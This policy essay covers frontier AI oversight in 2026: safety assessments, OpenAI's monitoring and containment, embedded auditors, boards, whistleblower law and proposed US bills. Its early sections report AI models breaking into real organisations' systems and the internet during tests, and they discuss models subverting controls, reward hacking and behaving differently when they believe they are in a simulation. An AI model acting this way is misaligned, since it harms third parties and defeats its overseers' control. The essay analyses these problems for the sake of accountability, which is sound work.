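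A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it. An inspector might agree that a shed with untested wiring is unlikely to burn down, because it isn't connected to the mains. That judgement gives the owner no reason to think the wiring is good, and it no longer holds once someone connects the power. METR had already reached a similar verdict in May, when it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026).

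METR's agreement should reassure people much more about the models of July 2026 than about their successors. It also relied heavily on a document that Anthropic had written, and a reader of such a document can find gaps in the reasoning but not a failed test that the document leaves out. Anthropic's own wording had become slightly less reassuring since its pilot report on the models of summer 2025. There, Anthropic had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", although that report covered only models already in public use.

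### Harm before release

The incidents of summer 2026 made it harder to argue that developers can wait until release to gather evidence that a model is safe enough. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. METR then investigated it and published its findings on 26 August. In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

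On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. The company says it notified everyone affected. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action during one of its tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that the target was a real software developer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also disclosed that advanced models reached real organisations during evaluations.

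Anthropic missed the January incident for about seven months because its first search, of roughly 141,000 test records, left out some records. It then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence than the first, although Anthropic relied on one of its models to find misconduct by others.

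People also disagreed about what the incidents showed. The instructions in Anthropic's four tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed that error and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. The error explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't settle whether a well-aligned model would have noticed and stopped. A model that believed its instructions would have had little reason to think it was harming anyone. But that is little reassurance, because a model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in a simulation can still do real damage if it is mistaken.

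Models are in some ways more dangerous during testing than after release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Testers also remove protections, because filters would hide what a model can do. The Claude models in the four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. So before a test starts, a developer needs evidence from another source that it is safe to run.

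### OpenAI's safeguards from training to release

Between August and November, OpenAI responded with new rules for each stage of a model's development and use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists the stages as research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before its release.

During research, the main aim is containment. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to look for ways out. By August the company was redesigning its network so that a single compromised program could not give a model internet access. Automated detectors also inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something suspicious, more powerful systems examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Before the Hugging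 Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but deciding to give the order could take much longer. Under the August procedure, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A model might therefore keep running for about an hour. OpenAI has since removed some of that delay. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

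All this is expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that didn't monitor its models could use that computing power to make them more capable.

For internal deployment, OpenAI promises to test a model's alignment and closely monitor how it behaves with staff. For external deployment, the company shifts its focus to misuse and misalignment when very large numbers of people use the model. It also describes how it will respond to incidents and disclose them.

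The most ambitious part of the response is OpenAI's proposal to require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, set out in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of earlier misalignment. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complications that make the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

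*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more detail. Several senior people, such as the head of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each document, and any of them could veto the run. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Staff should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as writing training data or grading other models.

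These guidelines are better than a safety check at release, because they require an argument before the dangerous work continues and name the people responsible for it. But as with the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, the reviewers all work for the company, in this case OpenAI, and aren't given a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A veto also won't help if nobody is willing to use it when a rival is about to get ahead.

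### When models do AI research

Internal use can last for months. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that OpenAI staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release and that Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally.

Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods, which the company gave to a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI suspended access. It then wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. OpenAI considers this a good argument for introducing models gradually,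 and it is one as long as the first failures are small enough to learn from.

That condition is hardest to meet when the model does AI research. A misaligned model that handles customers' emails may harm only those customers, but one that writes training data, grades other models or edits the monitoring software could pass its faults to the next model and make them harder to detect. It may also work close to the company's most valuable secrets, including the weights. Pistillo also describes the concern that models which improve their successors could set off rapid growth in capability that leaves people unable to understand, audit or control the result.

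Faster research also makes safety evidence go out of date sooner. Suppose a thorough assessment takes three months, and models normally change enough to need a new one every six. If AI doubles the pace of research, the company needs a new assessment every three months, and each one is obsolete the day it is finished. If the pace doubles again, each assessment is out of date halfway through, and the company is always relying on evidence about a weaker system.

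Anthropic may already be close to the first doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the company published in August with what it showed METR. In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates, so a safeguard that depends on whether the speedup has reached two is a poor one.

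Developers give internal use too little attention in the rules they write to comply with the law. California requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but lets them decide how. OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal deployment, while Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and described the use of Claude in development as ordinary business. Such use may well be ordinary for an AI company, but it isn't necessarily low-risk.

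Checking a whole company at regular intervals would fit this problem better than checking each model at its release. METR tried this in a pilot, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents were already doing significant engineering work. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that periodic assessments looked much more promising for misalignment than the usual focus on one model at its public release.

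The public may still see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot weigh for themselves.

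## Independent checking: auditors, boards and staff who speak up

Readers who can't see METR's evidence about Anthropic have to trust that METR judged it well and was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. A checker's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, what it may see, and whether it may publish its findings without the company's permission.

An academic who studies Claude through an ordinary subscription takes no money from Anthropic, needs nobody's approval and can publish anything, but sees only what a customer sees. A member of Anthropic's own safety team sees far more, but is paid by the company and can't freely publish internal findings. An outside auditor should have close to the employee's access and the academic's freedom. Companies have some good reasons to resist granting both, because an auditor with full access and freedom to publish could reveal trade secrets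 or security weaknesses.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Every company listed on an American stock exchange pays an outside accounting firm to check its accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen would have risked both fees by objecting to Enron's accounts. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in December 2001.

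Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires independent directors to hire the auditor, so managers can't dismiss one for being strict. The act also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. But the client still pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, and they think this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

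A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories there hired the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, economists assigned the auditor at random, paid it a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of its measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

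Refusing a company's money does less to make an AI evaluator independent than it would for an accountant, because the evaluator will still want access to the company's next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that the evaluator may soften a finding to stay on good terms with the company. They list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but don't yet recommend one.

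### The White House Accord

The Accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
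2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a software update accidentally disconnects one group of computers from the system that monitors for escape attempts. The engineers see no alerts and assume all is well. The internal team could find the gap by comparing a list of running jobs with a list of monitored ones, and the external auditor could find it by staging a fake escape and checking whether the alarm goes off. The board committee could then ask why nobody had noticed for three weeks. But if managers keep both the internal team and the auditor away from those computers, neither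 will find the gap, and both will send the committee reassuring reports.

Meta, one of the companies the Accord is supposed to restrain, had a large part in writing it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before the companies agreed to the Accord at a White House lunch. He sent round a draft before the lunch, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had joined the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in 2023.

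The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth commitment is weaker, because each company only has to "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

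Under the Accord's deadlines, an auditor could start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. Those standards are internal, so each company can write its own. The Accord has no penalties, no date by which an auditor must finish and no definition of a qualified auditor. On 31 December, a company could hire a consultancy with no experience of frontier models, ask for a report due in 2028 and still meet the deadline.

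Zuckerberg calls the Accord a start, and its text allows for laws or regulations later. It covers training, which is an advance on the promises of 2023, which concentrated on tests before release. Trump's adviser David Sacks took the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But they have accepted little accountability, since a company that ignores the Accord faces only embarrassment.

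### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the weeks before its release. For its o3 model in 2025, OpenAI gave testers such as METR and Apollo Research early versions and the final candidates, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their overseers, now considers such testing inadequate. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider can't learn that by questioning the model.

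An embedded assessor works inside the company. Anthropic promised to admit such people with the access of an employee, and on 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
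- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second study of its monitors.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing the task properly.
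- **Goodfire**, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

The terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and read their raw reasoning. They can also read selected alignment tests, many records of earlier runs and safety case documents. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The table compares Transluce's position with that of a financial auditor and that of the auditor the Accord calls for.

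| Test | Auditor of a listed company's accounts | External auditor under the Accord | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company | Not specified, but the company hires it | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who chooses? | Independent directors | The company | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team |
| What may it see? | Whatever it needs to support its opinion | Not specified | Selected material; OpenAI decides on further requests |
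| May it publish? | Yes, its opinion appears with the accounts | It reports to the board committee; publication not specified | Yes, after redactions, but no results on internal-only models |

The Accord's auditor ranks lowest because the companies have left so much open. A company could meet the Accord with an excellent auditor on generous terms or with a compliant one that sees three documents. Transluce is clearly better placed, but it still falls far short of a financial auditor on choice and access. A financial auditor that can't get the records it needs can refuse to give an opinion, which investors treat as a serious warning. Transluce has a weaker equivalent. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, but no law penalizes OpenAI for refusing.

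The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could mislead the public even if every published sentence is true. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but miss deception in a more capable internal one. Its public report would be allowed to describe only the first result. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor judges a company by its best-behaved system. OpenAI's board committee, which has power over the company, will receive the unredacted findings, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the committee acted on them.

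OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

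OpenAI's rules for the pilots also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people moving between the company and an assessor. Goodfire shows why such rules are needed. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public can't treat it as an independent check.

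Critics say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, Nightingale's researchers warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). In response to the earlier criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

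OpenAI did not have to admit anyone, and it chose credible assessors, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles include time to fix a problem before assessors publish it. This delay is reasonable when a finding would show criminals how to get past a filter, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a safety team lacks authority, because secrecy then mainly protects the company's reputation.

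### Graded audits and licensed verifiers

Because "audited" could mean anything from two weeks of testing to two years inside a company, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks or months and focuses on one system, using limited internal information. At AAL-2, auditors spend at least several months examining the whole company, reading internal records and interviewing staff in several departments. An AAL-3 audit runs for years, and auditors have full access to the models and authority to investigate anything. At AAL-4, auditors could detect deliberate deception by the company, which they can't reliably do at AAL-1 or AAL-2.

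Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best current practice in January and recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The OpenAI pilots have some features of AAL-2, such as access to training records, but they cover narrow subjects and restrict interviews, so they cannot assess the whole company. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work and influence from more auditing, helped write the proposal. The scale is still useful because it makes a company specify how thoroughly it has been audited.

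Some proposals, including several bills, would use licensed private verifiers. In the version that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield called "regulatory markets" in 2019, the government sets the result it wants and licenses private firms to make sure developers achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these firms, and the government withdraws the license of any firm that fails. The appeal is that a private verifier can attract expert engineers by matching what AI companies pay and can rewrite its tests in a week, whereas an agency may need years to change a regulation.

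Verifiers might compete to be lenient. Suppose one takes three months to review each model and rejects one in four, while another takes three weeks and approves everything. A developer in a close race will hire the faster one, even if its managers would prefer a stricter rule for all developers. The strict verifier then has to relax its standards or lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008, because the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

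Supporters of licensing reply that a verifier caught being lenient would lose its whole business. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the accounting board, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. This threat is weaker when there are few audits. If the overseer rechecks a random tenth of all approvals and always recognises a bad one, a verifier that wrongly approves 20 models has an 88% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>), but one that wrongly approves four has only a 34% chance. With a handful of frontier developers, an overseer would have to recheck most approvals, and would need much of the expertise that the private firms were supposed to supply.

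It would be better for a regulator to assign verifiers than for developers to choose them. If the regulator also paid them from a levy on the industry, as in the Gujarat experiment, verifiers could not win customers by being lenient. But the regulator would have few verifiers to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of evaluation, many of them for governments. They put Apollo's staff at 15 to 20, so the six people it is sending to OpenAI would have been about a third of the organisation.

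### Boards that can say no

Unlike outside auditors, directors can order a company's managers to stop. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides whether to accept them, and the committee oversees the result. Leadership also briefs the committee on tests of major models, so the directors have learned about safety largely from the people they supervise. Transluce's unredacted report should give them a second source.

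On the four tests, directors do well on access and badly on publication, since boards rarely disclose their disagreements. Their independence also depends on their other duties. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI. Those nine have to protect both the foundation's mission and the company's investors. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board, under an agreement with California's attorney general.

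The restructuring agreements with California and Delaware are meant to resolve that conflict in favour of safety. Their most important concession, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), another campaign, is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Few companies have such a rule, though an outsider would struggle to prove that a director had broken it.

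Formal power can also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. Any committee thinking of stopping a release that employees and investors are counting on will remember this, even though the dispute wasn't about one dangerous model.

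### Staff who speak up

Boards and auditors often need an insider to tell them where to look. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns several months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers (Basu describes the report). Jacob Coxon criticised Anthropic while resigning, and the organisations that wrote to the Senate in September cited several whistleblowers' accounts. Such accounts can be mistaken or incomplete, since an employee may not know why managers rejected a warning, but they can still be the first sign that a company's documents are wrong.

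California's SB 53 legally protects some of these people. A developer may not punish or silence an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

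SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers an unmonitored model may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to a newspaper.

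Federal law mostly protects people who report fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley protects researchers at listed companies, such as Google and, since November, Anthropic, who report that managers misled shareholders about safety. But if a company has described a danger honestly to investors and carried on anyway, its researchers have no fraud to report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, aimed to protect AI workers who report dangers as well as crimes.

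Contracts can silence people even when the law would protect them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them. Even without such a contract, employees whose wealth is mostly in their company's shares have a financial reason to keep quiet.

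A worried employee might naturally turn to an embedded assessor, but the current rules discourage it. NPR reports that if someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, and it has a legitimate interest in controlling who discusses its secrets. But an employee can't safely report a manager if the company hears about the conversation first. SB 53 doesn't list outside auditors among the people who may receive a protected report, and none of the Accord's four layers includes a channel for staff. A simple fix would be for a legislature to protect confidential reports to any accredited auditor, provided the auditor doesn't publish trade secrets.

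## Government oversight: voluntary testing, power to block, and licensing

Auditors, directors and employees can warn that a model is dangerous, but if a company is determined to release it, only a government can make it stop. Officials could have any of five degrees of control over a frontier model, from weakest to strongest:

1. Seeing: they can read the developer's safety policies, test results and incident reports.
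2. Testing: they, or people they approve, can examine the model itself.
3. Ordering corrections: they can require a specific fix, such as better filters, while the model stays in use.
4. Blocking: they can stop a release or withdraw a model that they find too dangerous.
5. Licensing: nobody may release a model until they approve it.

A power to block lets developers release a model unless officials find a danger in time and can justify stopping it, whereas licensing bars release until the developer persuades officials that the model is safe enough. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers finish 24 frontier models a year, a proper review takes six weeks, and the regulator has two review teams. The teams could review about 17 models a year. With only a power to block, the other seven or so would be released without review. Under licensing, they would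 be held back until a team was free, which would also delay their benefits to the public.

American law on frontier models mostly gives officials information about them, not the power to block them. California officials receive incident reports under SB 53, and federal officials received safety test results under Biden's 2023 order until Trump revoked it. Some senators have wanted licensing for years. A 2023 proposal from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal called for an independent body to license companies that build models such as GPT-4, on condition that they manage risks, test before release and report incidents. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed barring advanced AI systems from interstate commerce until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced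 AI systems going to market* (2025). Congress passed neither proposal.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Federal testing of frontier models began as voluntary. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine new models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become CAISSI. It can advise developers but has no power to demand a model or stop a release.

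The administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to prepare a framework, which they completed in August.

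The first was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The second was a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

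Under the order the White House published, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which might be banks or electricity companies. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days, and it doesn't say how long the partners should have the model before everyone else. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Bloomberg Government by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, describes this simply as a 30-day review period, which suggests a month's check before the public gets the model.

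If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, early access lets defenders such as power companies find and fix them before criminals have the same model. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of repairs, and it directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. This approach makes sense for cyberattacks because software can be repaired in days. It would do much less against a model that helps design a pathogen, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. The order doesn't cover that danger, because a model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall below its threshold.

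Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score well on them, or to do badly on purpose. It also avoids publishing a list of attack techniques. But the public can't tell whether the threshold is strict, and developers may not know either, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

The order therefore provides for testing with the developer's consent. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

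### Permission in practice

OpenAI's experience that summer looked much like preclearance. The company showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do and explained its release plans. At the government's request, it then launched them only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, concluded that this formalised government approval as a condition of public release. At that point officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework.

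Other observers describe the same arrangement. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls it ad hoc governance, in which the White House makes the final decision on releases through executive orders and export control directives. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

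"Formalised" overstates the GPT-5.6 case, since the company had no application to file and could lawfully have refused. But a developer that hopes for federal contracts and needs permission to export its technology has good reasons to agree when the White House asks. The government thus has something close to a licensing power, without the published standard, deadline, written decision and appeal that normally come with one. As a result, a company that officials dislike can't find out what it would have to prove, and if officials allow the release of a dangerous model, the public has no way to learn their reasons.

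### Three bills before Congress

Congress could replace this informal power with a legal one. By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were under discussion. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, began as a small part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. They introduced the draft's core as its own bill seven weeks later, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. She is still discussing it with Obernolte, who has not formally joined her.

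Also on 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, then a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act the next day.

All three proposals would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up regular evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them, drawing mainly on the account by Hashim and colleagues. Its details of the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, and Trahan may have changed them in the revision.

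| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who sets safety standards? | No binding federal standards | The government decides whether to approve a model | The government |
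| Who may stop a release? | The government; in July, the Commerce Secretary or a court | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what showing? | In July, an imminent catastrophic risk | None; the developer needs approval first | The model appears unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Strongest power | Blocking | Licensing | Blocking |

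The July text best shows how a power to block might work. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that developers had heavier duties if they and their affiliates had spent enough on AI development over the previous 36 months. This spending test has an advantage over California's annual revenue test because a well-funded start-up with no customers can still train a dangerous model. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined catastrophic risk by the same scale of harm as California's SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

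Licensed private verifiers would have monitored the largest developers and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could have acted first by suspending or limiting a model's development, release or internal use. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, a provisional order would have lasted about 45 days and a final order up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. The power to limit a model is useful because a secretary who can only ban it or leave it alone may hesitate to do either. With a power to order corrections, the secretary could require a better filter while other users continued to use the model.

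Trahan's revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), but it is still the least prescriptive of the three bills. In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. That omission is serious because the system depends on verifiers whom a company might mislead.

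MONITOR has the strongest power on the scale, but Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest bill, and they have a good case. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. A licence for public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its model. SAFE would also make developers liable for some harms and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

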